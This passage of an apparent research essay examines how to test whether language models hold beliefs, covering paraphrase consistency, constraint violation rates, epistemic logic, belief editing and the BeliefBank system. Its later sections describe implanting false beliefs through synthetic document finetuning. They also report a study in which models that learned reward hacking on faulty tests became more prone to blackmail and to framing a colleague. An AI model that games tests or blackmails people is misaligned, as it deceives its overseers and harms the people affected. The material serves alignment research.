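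This arithmetic explains much of the difference between the models that Thomas and Thomas tested. DeepSeek V3 answered 96.4% of all the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86%, a gap of about 10 points. But DeepSeek got every wording right for 82% of the theorems and Haiku for only 50%. If the errors had been independent, the models would have got all six wordings right for about 80% and 40% of the theorems. The actual figures are somewhat higher because each model's errors tend to cluster on certain theorems. We would expect this if a model believed some theorems firmly and had no settled opinion on the rest.

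The most lenient rule would count a model as believing a claim if it answers "yes" to at least one wording of the question. Faghih and colleagues use a similar rule to estimate what a model knows. They count a question as known if at least one wording gets the correct answer. In some cases this adds about 30 percentage points to a model's accuracy, which they take as a sign that the model has knowledge it cannot reliably retrieve. But each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess, and with yes/no questions a few wordings are enough to make the rule unreliable. If coin tosses decided the answers to six wordings, at least one answer would be "yes" more than 98% of the time.

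A workable rule has to lie between these two, and should probably weight some wordings more than others. If a model says yes to "Are eagles birds?" and no to "Is an eagle a type of bird?", the mismatch counts heavily against the belief, because both questions are short and use common words. A "no" to a question with two nested negations counts for less, because people also get such questions wrong. The cut-off depends on the purpose, as with Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. A tester who chooses 90% or 95% is deciding how reliable a prediction has to be.

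## Must a believer also accept what follows from the belief?

Rewording a question tests the same proposition again, while asking about an implication tests a different one. Anyone who believes that eagles are birds should presumably also accept that eagles have feathers and lay eggs. Kassner and colleagues used both examples to explain belief in 2021. If a model calls eagles birds but denies that they have feathers, at least one of its answers is probably wrong, though it is harder to say whether the model fails to believe that eagles are birds.

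### Strict and defeasible implications

One statement entails another if the second cannot be false while the first is true. "Eagles are birds and all birds have feathers" entails "eagles have feathers". "Eagles are birds" does not entail "eagles lay eggs", because that also depends on whether birds lay eggs. Someone who thought that only reptiles lay eggs could consistently believe that eagles are birds that don't lay eggs. So if a model answers no to "Do eagles lay eggs?", it may not believe that eagles are birds, it may have a false belief about birds, or it may have failed to combine two beliefs. The tester can narrow down the cause by asking "Do birds lay eggs?"

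"Birds lay eggs" does not mean that every bird lays eggs, since males and chicks lay none. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) studies such sentences, which linguists call generics. No fixed percentage makes a generic true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although many ducks never do. "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are.

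Conclusions from generics are defeasible, meaning they are reasonable until further information overturns them. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, but anyone who learns that Tweety is a penguin should withdraw that conclusion. By contrast, if some premises entail a conclusion, they still entail it no matter how many premises are added.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, about defeasible and deductive inference. If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, the models should say that one can defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute, but that this does not follow deductively. If *all* cats are cute, they should say that it does. On average, the models said yes about 80% of the time to the defeasible question and about 75% of the time to each deductive question. They barely distinguished the three questions, and some may simply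 have been inclined to say yes. Newer models may do better.

A tester who treats a defeasible implication as strict will count sensible answers, such as the earlier ones about platypuses, as errors.

### Counting violations

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual measure of how well a model's answers follow a set of rules. The models in the paper read two sentences and judged whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. These judgements constrain one another. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. A tester can check whether a model follows this rule by comparing its answers with each other, without knowing which answers are right.

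A model violates a rule of the form "if A, then B" only when it accepts A and does not accept B, so a model that rejects A satisfies the rule automatically. Li and colleagues therefore calculated two rates. The global rate is the share of all cases that are violations, and the conditional rate is the share of violations among cases in which the model accepts the premise of a rule. BERT, a widely used model at the time, gave conflicting answers about contradiction for 18.1% of all sentence pairs, but for 59.6% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one direction.

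The conditional rate is the constraint violation rate, written τ. Kassner and colleagues adopted it for *BeliefBank* and counted individual rules:

τ = (rules whose premise the model accepts but whose conclusion it does not) / (rules whose premise the model accepts)

They defined consistency as 1 − τ. Suppose a model says that a swallow is a bird, has wings, lays eggs, is a fish and has gills, but is not a mammal and has no fur. The tester applies six rules:

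| Rule | Accepts the premise? | Accepts the conclusion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it is a bird, it has wings | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a bird, it lays eggs | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a bird, it is not a fish | Yes | No | Violated |
| If it is a fish, it has gills | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| If it is a fish, it is not a bird | Yes | No | Violated |
| If it is a mammal, it has fur | No | No | Does not count |

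The model accepts five premises and violates two rules, so τ is 2/5 and consistency is 60%. If the model correctly denied that swallows have gills while still calling the swallow a fish, it would be more accurate, but it would violate a third rule and its consistency would fall to 40%.

### Saying no to everything

If the model answered no to every premise, no rule would count and τ would be 0/0. Whether we call that undefined or perfect consistency, the model would have violated no rule, so a model can easily avoid contradicting itself by believing nothing.

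Kassner and colleagues added some weaker rules in the reverse direction. One is that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. They say these rules "discourage the trivial solution that everything is false". The rules penalize a model for denying that a poodle is a dog while accepting that it has a tail. But a model that also denied that it has a tail would satisfy them, so they don't exclude the trivial solution altogether.

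A rule without a premise excludes a model that accepts nothing. Kassner and colleagues gave their 2023 system a preference for accepting exactly one of a statement and its negation, and required it to accept at least one answer to each multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues point out that a correct answer can serve as a rule whose premise is always true. If a tester used only such rules, the violation rate would be the ordinary error rate.

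A model that says yes to everything can also score well on consistency. It satisfies every rule with a positive conclusion, such as "if something is a bird, it has wings", and breaks only rules that exclude something. Macaw, the model behind *BeliefBank*, had some of this bias. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and they included "a poodle is a bathroom". Its consistency before any repair was 72.5%. Of the 2,612 rules, 776 made two categories mutually exclusive, which gave a model with this bias many chances to break one. With fewer such rules, Macaw could have scored as more consistent with the same answers.

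The violation rate also depends on whether the rules are correct. People selected the *BeliefBank* implications from a database of common knowledge, and some have exceptions. The software weighted each rule when repairing answers, but τ counts every violation equally. The answer that a Manx cat has no tail can therefore count against a model as much as the answer that a poodle is not an animal.

A model may not accept a rule even when the rule is true. If it answers that poodles are dogs but have no tails, it may also believe that dogs have no tails. Its beliefs would then be consistent, though not all true. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking the model directly whether dogs have tails, at the risk of adding more unreliable answers. In their 2023 system, they similarly asked the model whether the premises implied the conclusion. They also stated the background belief as a premise, so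 that "giraffes give live birth" followed from "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".

### Vipers, vertebrates and brains

Hase and colleagues tested implications in both directions in 2021. They trained small models to label statements true or false, using pairs of statements from the LeapOfThought dataset. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" implies "A viper has a brain". When the models correctly accepted the main statement, they labelled the implied one correctly 85.6% of the time.

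The same rule implies that a viper with no brain is not a vertebrate, because "if A, then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". But when the models denied what the main statement implied, they rejected the main statement only 16.5% of the time.

The same pairs of answers, such as that a viper is a vertebrate and that it has no brain, violate the rule in both directions. The two scores differ because they have different denominators, so the gap doesn't show that the models can reason forwards but not backwards. Suppose a model accepts 1,000 main statements and gets 856 of their implications right, which is 85.6%. That leaves 144 conflicts. Suppose it also rejects 28 main statements along with their implications. It has then denied 172 implications, but it rejected the main statement too in only 28 of those cases, or 16%. A model that accepts nearly every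 main statement will almost inevitably have a low contrapositive score unless it makes very few mistakes about the implications.

The 85.6% figure isn't strong evidence that the models inferred anything, either. A model could have learned separately that vipers are vertebrates and, from texts about snakes, that they have brains. It would then get both statements right without inferring one from the other.

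Hase and colleagues report that when the models had wrongly labelled the main statement false, they still got the implied statement right 58.3% of the time. That is 27 percentage points lower than when they had labelled the main statement correctly, which suggests that the answers were not independent. But this could also happen without inference, because a model that has read a lot about vipers is more likely to get both statements right than one that has read little. A tester could learn more by changing the model's answer to one statement and seeing whether its answer to the other changes.

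False beliefs can also help show whether a model draws inferences. Texts about swallows rarely mention gills, so a model that answers yes to both "swallows are fish" and "swallows have gills" may well have derived one from the other. Macaw did this in an example from *BeliefBank*. But a model that also accepts that a poodle is a bathroom might have accepted the gills anyway. The tester would need to show that the model attributes gills more often to animals it calls fish than to other animals.

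### Inference in current models

Recent models handle contrapositives much better when all the premises are in the prompt. In one question from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, the model reads that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and then has to say whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the correct answer is still yes.

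In tests run in April 2026, OpenAI's o4-mini got both versions of such questions right 98.6% of the time. The figures were 95.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 93.8% for GPT-5.4 and 92.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 72.4%, although it had answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly. When the researchers raised its reasoning effort, its score on contrapositives rose to 94.5%.

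More reasoning did not always help. On questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the groups of related questions consistently without extended reasoning but only 20% with it. The model had started answering "Cannot be determined" to questions that had definite answers, and did so 119 times in 250 questions. It had probably just become too cautious, but a tester who required a "yes" would conclude that it had lost many beliefs.

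We cannot compare these scores directly with the 16.5% from 2021, because Hase and colleagues asked separately about two facts that a model might have learned. Here the model reads the rule and the fact together and only has to combine them. People can also pass a logic exam while holding conflicting beliefs, because nobody has asked them to consider those beliefs together.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied how well implications fit the probabilities that pretrained models assign to words. For instance, they compared how likely a model was to complete "A Golden Retriever is a" with "dog" and with "mammal". Raw probabilities are low when many continuations are acceptable, so the researchers first adjusted these probabilities to estimate whether the model treated each word as acceptable.

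Richardson and colleagues also accounted for how easily an implication can be satisfied by chance. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and only one of these violates "if A, then B", so coin tosses would satisfy the rule 75% of the time. With two premises, the figure would be 87.5%. They counted a model as consistent on an item only if it did better than coin tosses would.

Larger models were generally less consistent. The 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was consistent on 79.7% of the single-premise items, and the 12-billion-parameter version on 45.2%. Consistency fell from 68.7% to 50.0% between Meta's one- and eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and from 82.8% to 64.1% between the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

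The formula behind these scores helps explain the pattern. Richardson and colleagues treated the two predictions as independent, so the probability of satisfying the rule is 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B)). A model that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.5 scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is worse than chance. A model that gives "dog" 0.2 and "mammal" 0.3 scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, which passes. A model can therefore do well by giving the premise a low probability, as a model that answers no to everything does.

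Since all dogs are mammals, nobody should be more confident that an animal is a dog than that it is a mammal. Yet the largest Gemma model gave the broader conclusion a higher probability than the premise in only 30% of cases, compared with 65% for the smallest. This would be a fault in a set of beliefs, but "dog" is the more natural completion, as it was for the poodle earlier, and the adjustment may not fully remove this preference. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse at reasoning. Separate yes/no questions about "dog" and "mammal" would be a better test of belief, because a higher probability for one word would not lower the probability of the other.

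### The problem of logical omniscience

The strictest semantic test, which nobody could pass, would require a believer to accept everything that a belief entails. The axioms of arithmetic, a short list of basic assumptions about numbers, entail infinitely many theorems. Under this test, anyone who believed the axioms would have to believe all of those theorems, including ones that no mathematician has yet proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

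Contradictions are a further problem for the requirement that a model believe everything its beliefs entail, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. A model whose answers included both that spiders give live birth and that they do not would have to believe, for example, that the moon is larger than the sun. A tester who insisted on the requirement would have to conclude that the model either had no beliefs or believed everything.

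The problem is old in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Jaakko Hintikka developed the field's best-known approach in 1962, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible given its information. Belief works much the same way, except that the real world need not be among those the agent considers possible.

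Suppose Maria, who is indoors, can hear rain but doesn't know what day it is. She considers seven kinds of world possible, one for each day of the week, and it is raining in all of them. She therefore believes that it is raining but not that it is Tuesday. Now suppose that in all these worlds the street is wet if it is raining. Then the street is wet in all of them, so Maria also believes that the street is wet. The same argument applies to any consequence of her beliefs, however long it would take her to work it out.

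*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) lists two results of the standard system. First, an agent knows every tautology, a statement that is true because of its logical form, such as "either it is raining or it is not". Second, an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Mathematical theorems are also true in all possible worlds, so Maria believes them all, even if she has never studied mathematics.

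This approach does have an advantage for anyone who wants to ignore wording, because it counts all paraphrases of a sentence as one belief. "The swallow is a bird" and "Die Schwalbe ist ein Vogel" are true in exactly the same worlds, so Maria cannot believe one and not the other. But the approach also counts all theorems as one belief, since they are all true in every world.

### From lists of sentences to explicit belief

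The syntactic approach avoids omniscience by treating an agent's beliefs as a list of sentences. Including some sentences doesn't require including any others. The list can contain "eagles are birds" and "all birds have feathers" without "eagles have feathers", and it can contain contradictions without containing every sentence. The yes-answer test produces a list like this.

If an agent's beliefs are just a list of sentences, trivial differences in wording matter. An agent could believe "it is cold and wet" but not "it is wet and cold", although most people would say these are the same belief. A bare list also does not explain why believers normally draw obvious conclusions.

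In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a revised version of his 1984 Stanford thesis, Kurt Konolige added rules of inference to the list. In his model, an agent has a set of basic sentences and some rules for deriving others, and it believes whatever it can derive. The rules need not be complete. An agent might be able to derive "eagles have feathers" from "eagles are birds" and "all birds have feathers", yet lack the rules needed for a long proof. Konolige also showed how his model relates to possible-world models, which require an agent to believe far more of what follows from its beliefs.

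In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) criticized both the possible-worlds and the syntactic approaches. He distinguished what an agent explicitly believes from what it implicitly believes, which includes everything that follows from its explicit beliefs. Maria may explicitly believe the axioms of arithmetic and only implicitly believe a theorem she has never heard of.

To describe explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which can leave a statement undecided or support both the statement and its negation. Maria can therefore explicitly believe contradictory things without believing everything, and she need not believe every theorem. The order of words makes no difference, because any situation that supports "cold and wet" also supports "wet and cold". Some of the demands are still odd. For example, if Maria explicitly believes that it is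 raining, she must also explicitly believe that it is raining or that quarks have spin, even if she has never heard of quarks.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern addressed this by adding awareness. In their account, an agent explicitly believes a statement if it implicitly believes the statement and is aware of it. Maria isn't aware of statements about quarks, so she has no explicit beliefs about them. In *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, Giordani describes this as the standard way to distinguish the two kinds of belief, but proposes an alternative to deal with two problems he sees in it.

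To use this account, somebody has to decide what awareness includes. If any set of sentences is allowed, Maria may be aware of "cold and wet" but not of "wet and cold", and her beliefs again depend too much on wording. The account also has difficulty with contradictions. If the agent's implicit beliefs have to be true together in at least one possible world, it cannot explicitly believe both a statement and its negation. The account would then be a poor description of a model that answers yes to both. Levesque's version could describe such a model.

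A language model's explicit beliefs might be the statements it readily says yes to, and its implicit beliefs might be everything those statements entail. Only the explicit beliefs would help a tester predict the model's next answer. But a model has no fixed list of explicit beliefs, and what it readily accepts can depend on how long it reasons. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, accepted many more conclusions from contrapositives when it had more time to reason. A report of a model's explicit beliefs should therefore state how much reasoning the tester allowed.

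### A combined semantic test

Kassner and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that a test could also require yes to paraphrases and implications, but they did not say how many or which. A workable version has to ask for less than all of them and has to allow for the model's other beliefs. It could be written as follows. A model believes a statement *s* if:

1. it answers yes when asked whether *s* is true;
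2. it answers yes to at least a share *a* of a chosen set of rewordings of *s*;
3. it answers yes to at least a share *b* of a chosen set of near implications of *s*, counting only those for which it also accepts the necessary background beliefs, and at least *n* of them count.

A near implication takes only a step or two to reach. The share in the third condition is one minus the constraint violation rate for the rules that start from *s*. The minimum number *n* is needed because a model that rejected all the background beliefs would otherwise have no implications to be tested on.

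Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model believes that a swallow is a bird. The model answers yes to the plain question and to five of six rewordings (83%). The tester then considers four implications: that swallows have feathers, have beaks, lay eggs and can fly. When asked about birds in general, the model answers yes for feathers, beaks and eggs but no to "Can birds fly?", perhaps because some birds, such as penguins, can't. The tester therefore leaves out flying. The model accepts two of the remaining three implications (67%), denying only that swallows have beaks. If *a* is 0.8 and *n* is 3, the model believes that a swallow is a bird when *b* is 0.6 but not when *b* is 0.75.

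The tester's choice of implications matters at least as much as the choice of rewordings. "A swallow is an animal" follows from its being a bird, but it would also follow from its being a fish, so accepting it tells us little. "A swallow has feathers" is more informative because only birds have feathers. But the model may have read that swallows have feathers, so less familiar animals, or kinds invented for the test, would give better evidence. The tester could tell the model that an unfamiliar species is a bird and ask whether it has feathers. A yes would show that the model can apply what it believes about birds, though not that it already had a belief about the species.

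The thresholds depend on the tester's purpose, as any cut-off for rewordings does. They should allow some failures, because even a coherent believer may accept two premises and reject what they jointly entail. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two claims, that an animal on an island is a bird and that all birds on the island have red beaks. The probability that the animal has a red beak must be at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, but it need not be higher, so the person could say yes to both premises and no to the conclusion without making a mistake. If both premises had a probability of 0.95, the conclusion would need at least 0.9, and a "no" would be much harder to justify. It makes sense to count only implications whose premises the model accepts with high confidence, provided that its confidence fairly measures how strongly it believes them.

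Finally, the tester has to decide whether belief is all or nothing. Hase and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. A tester could report, for example, that the model accepted the statement in 83% of rewordings and accepted 67% of the implications tested. Averaging the two figures would hide whether the model did worse on rewordings or on implications. A model that accepts every rewording but few implications has a stable answer but makes little use of it. If a model accepts the implications but not all the rewordings, it may just have trouble with the language.

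## When one answer is changed, do the related answers change with it?

As the example of the vipers showed, a tester cannot tell whether one of a model's answers depends on another just by comparing the answers it already gives. Similarly, if two clocks always agree, one may drive the other, or somebody may have set both by the radio. A person could find out by moving the hands of one clock and watching whether the other changes. A tester can likewise change one of a model's answers and see which others change.

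A real change in a model's belief should also change its answers about paraphrases and consequences of that belief, but not its other answers. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to accept that a viper is a vertebrate. It should then also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and that a viper has a brain, while its answers about whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should stay the same. A model that changes only its answer to the original sentence has just learned to say "true" to a string of words, and if all its answers change, the intervention has probably damaged the model.

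Logic does not always settle which answers should change. Suppose a model accepts that vipers are vertebrates, that all vertebrates have brains and that vipers have brains. If a tester makes the model deny the last statement, it has to give up one of the other two to stay consistent, but it could give up either. The test is clearer when the tester adds a premise and checks whether the model accepts its consequences.

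### Changing an answer inside the model

A model's answers depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hase and colleagues changed the parameters of their small models to correct one wrong answer at a time. They tried both ordinary training steps on a single sentence and a learned optimizer, a second network they had trained to calculate a change that would correct the answer without changing unrelated ones.

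In one experiment, researchers corrected models that had wrongly labelled statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" false. The learned optimizer corrected all of these labels, and afterwards the models labelled 75.5% of the implied statements correctly. With ordinary training they labelled 72.5% correctly, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

It is fairer to compare the 75.5% with the 85.6% that the models scored when they had accepted the main statement from the start. The 58.3% from before the correction is not a fair baseline for consistency, because a model that rejects a premise can deny the conclusion without contradicting itself. The models seem to have accepted the consequences of corrected statements less reliably, though they may also have known less about the animals they had got wrong.

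The score's rise from 58.3% to 75.5% still shows that the corrections changed implied answers more often than other answers. For the score to rise by 17 points, at least 17% of the implied answers must have changed, while the same corrections changed only about 5% of the answers to randomly chosen statements.

But the related answers may have changed only because they were about the same animal. The viper experiment had no control for this, but another experiment did. Changing a model's answer about which award Mary Good received should not affect its answer about where she studied. After such changes, unrelated answers about the same person stayed the same in only 47.9% of cases, compared with 63.5% for randomly chosen prompts. If changing one answer tends to change others about the same subject, even unrelated ones, this effect may explain some of the apparent inference about vipers and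 brains.

Many of the answers that changed were probably never settled beliefs. On a set of questions about people and organizations, about 96% of the models' right answers stayed the same when a different answer was corrected, but only 75% of their wrong answers did. The wrong answers that did change mostly became other wrong answers.

Hase and colleagues then took 10,444 factual claims, reversed the model's answer to each in turn and recorded which other answers changed. On average, one reversal changed about 180 others. The researchers found no reason why particular claims were connected and described the pattern as "essentially random". Some claims were far more influential than others. The most disruptive 5% of reversals each turned at least 211 right answers into wrong ones. When reversing the answer to claim A changed the answer to claim B, and reversing B changed C, reversing A changed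 C only two-thirds of the time.

Making several corrections in a row did more damage. After ten, the models kept only about 7% of their unrelated answers about the same person, even with the best method. This may reveal more about the method than about the beliefs, since an edit can disrupt an answer that never depended on the one being corrected. A gentler way to change a model's beliefs would be to train it on texts, which is how it normally learns.

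### Implanting a belief with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document finetuning. For each false claim, they described a world in which it was true. The description can settle questions that logic leaves open, for instance whether a year would be the same length if gravity were weaker at a distance than it is. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

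They implanted 24 false claims, which fell into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
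- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues use three criteria to measure *belief depth*, their term for the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. The first is generality, which means that the model uses the claim in related tasks. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, should use the higher figure when it writes software for an oven and allow for extra wear on the ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness, which means that the model keeps to the claim under scrutiny and in argument. The third is that the model's internal activity represents the claim the same way it represents true statements.

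They compared their document-based method with a system prompt and with AlphaEdit. The system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, was the one they judged most convincing of 20. AlphaEdit is a technique that alters the parameters associated with a particular fact. The documents and the system prompt both achieved generality, meaning that the model used the claim in tasks several steps removed from it. AlphaEdit largely failed to achieve this.

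Only training on documents also produced robust beliefs. In one test, the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim, but the model trained on documents usually kept it, except when the claim was blatantly false. Longer reasoning also made little difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

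The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text, it could point out that the law was false. In Schwitzgebel's terms, this looks like an in-between case. A tester who gave the model only physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law, while one who only asked it to find errors would not have.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were, from rewordings of a single description to many kinds of document. The model answered direct questions about the claim roughly equally well in every case, but it used the claim much more in related tasks when the documents were more diverse. Two models could therefore pass the yes-answer test equally well even though a belief had spread much further in one than in the other.

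These results depend on another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores don't show how common those were.

To study the model's internal activity, the researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were the most blatant errors. It did the same when the claims were implanted through the system prompt, even though the model often abandoned those claims in debate. So when a probe like this classifies a claim as true, that doesn't guarantee the model robustly believes it.

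Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and training probes to tell these apart as well. On topics left out of their training, the probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers add that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. Their documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that.

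A change of belief should also leave unrelated answers unchanged, but the method altered some of them. One implanted claim was that an expert panel had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When the researchers trained the model only on documents about this claim, it mentioned the drug when answering general questions about health policy. Mixing in web pages and putting a marker at the start of each document reduced the problem but did not remove it.

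### Beliefs switched on by a prompt

Training a new model for each false claim takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and tested it on claims it had not seen.

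Their *belief rate* is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a claim, it nearly always said where the claim had come from, so its low score doesn't mean that it ignored the claims.

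The new model was less robust than models trained on a single claim, backing down more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authorities against it. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate. But Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training a model on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

They also trained the model to answer as usual when the tag was empty, so the claim is meant to influence a whole conversation but have no effect once the tag is emptied. Within that conversation, the claim can change related answers, as a belief should. But Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require tendencies that stay fairly stable unless new evidence comes in, and emptying the tag gives the model no evidence against the claim.

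### When an implanted belief meets later training

Beliefs should also affect what a model learns from new experience. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test without doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. A line in the training prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief would have the same effect.

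Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. It therefore did well on adapted versions of the generality and robustness tests from *Believe It or Not*. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat.

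After learning to cheat, the model became more prone to acts such as blackmail and framing a colleague. Learning to cheat should not have made it worse in these other ways if it had fully absorbed the belief that cheating was acceptable. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents.

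Jose and Stastny think the method works better for creating a new association than for overriding an old one. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, the model did adopt those views after it learned to cheat. The idea that cheating is acceptable worked when it was in the training prompt, but it is arguably partly a value judgement, and a model's values may not respond to documents as its factual beliefs do. A belief can therefore pass many tests of depth and still lack a consequence that matters to the people who implanted it.

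### Repairing the record of a model's answers

A different approach leaves the model as it is and corrects a stored record of its answers. This is how *BeliefBank* works, the 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues. They tested it with 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, and put the questions to the model Macaw in ten batches. For each batch, the full system goes through these steps:

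1. It asks Macaw whether each statement is true and stores the statement, the label and the confidence.
2. It combines all the stored answers with the 2,612 rules. Each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it.
3. A program called a solver searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a rule costs the weight of the rule, and overturning an answer costs Macaw's confidence in it, multiplied by a scaling factor.
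4. The system changes the stored labels to match the solution.
5. In the next batch, it adds three stored answers to each question as a reminder. If the question is whether a swallow has gills, a reminder could be that a swallow is not a fish.

Computer scientists call the task in the third step weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). The conditions may be impossible to satisfy together, so the solver maximizes the total weight of the conditions it satisfies.

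In an invented example, a model answers yes when asked whether a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.95), whether it is a fish (0.4) and whether it has gills (0.5). Being a bird excludes being a fish (weight 1.0) and having gills (weight 0.8). The example uses unscaled confidences to keep the sums simple.

| Statements rejected | Penalty for rejecting them | Penalty for broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
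| None | 0 | 1.0 + 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Fish | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gills | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fish and gills | 0.4 + 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bird | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The three remaining options reject "bird" together with something else, and have a higher penalty than rejecting "bird" alone. The solution with the lowest penalty is to reject "fish" and "gills", which keeps the answer that the swallow is a bird.

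Suppose instead that the confidence in "bird" is 0.85. The penalty for rejecting "bird" is then only 0.85, so the solver selects this solution, and the record describes the swallow as a fish with gills that is not a bird. The labels satisfy every rule, but all three are false. The solver can only weigh the model's answers against one another and against the rules, not against facts about swallows.

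More connections can keep a true answer from being rejected. Suppose the model also accepts that a swallow has feathers (0.9), and a rule with a weight of 0.5 says that anything with feathers is a bird. Rejecting "bird" now breaks this rule too, for a total penalty of at least 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35, so rejecting "fish" and "gills" again has the lower penalty. Something similar happened in the experiment when Macaw accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with many other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

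Rules that connect answers can also make a correct answer wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Under weak rules, these features suggest that an animal is a cat, and the combined penalties for breaking those rules led the solver to relabel the rat as a cat.

### What the BeliefBank results show

Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of true statements that a system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. They defined consistency as one minus the constraint violation rate.

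| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Reminders chosen at random from answers about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| Solver and relevant reminders | 86.6 | 97.0% |

The high consistency of the last two methods is unsurprising, because the solver tries to avoid breaking the same rules that the measure checks. The gain in accuracy is more interesting, but part of it comes from how the answer key was made. People labelled by hand only the statements that did not follow from others, and Kassner and colleagues used the rules to work out the remaining labels, so the solver enforced rules that had helped to produce the answer key. People had also checked the rules for accuracy, so the system gained true information from outside the model as well as coherence.

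We learn more about the model from reminders, because Macaw itself gives the new answer. When asked directly, it said that swallows have gills, but it denied this when reminded that a swallow is not a fish. Relevant reminders also made Macaw's answers more consistent, which suggests that the swallow was not an isolated case.

Kassner and colleagues also report a case they regard as a failure. After Macaw was given the false reminder that a poodle is not a mammal, it no longer answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a dog. The new answer is wrong and lowers accuracy, but since all dogs are mammals, it is the answer a believer should give if they accept the reminder.

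### Letting the model supply the rules

*BeliefBank* needs people to provide the rules. In the 2023 system, called REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues got them from the model. For the question of whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, REFLEX works like this:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
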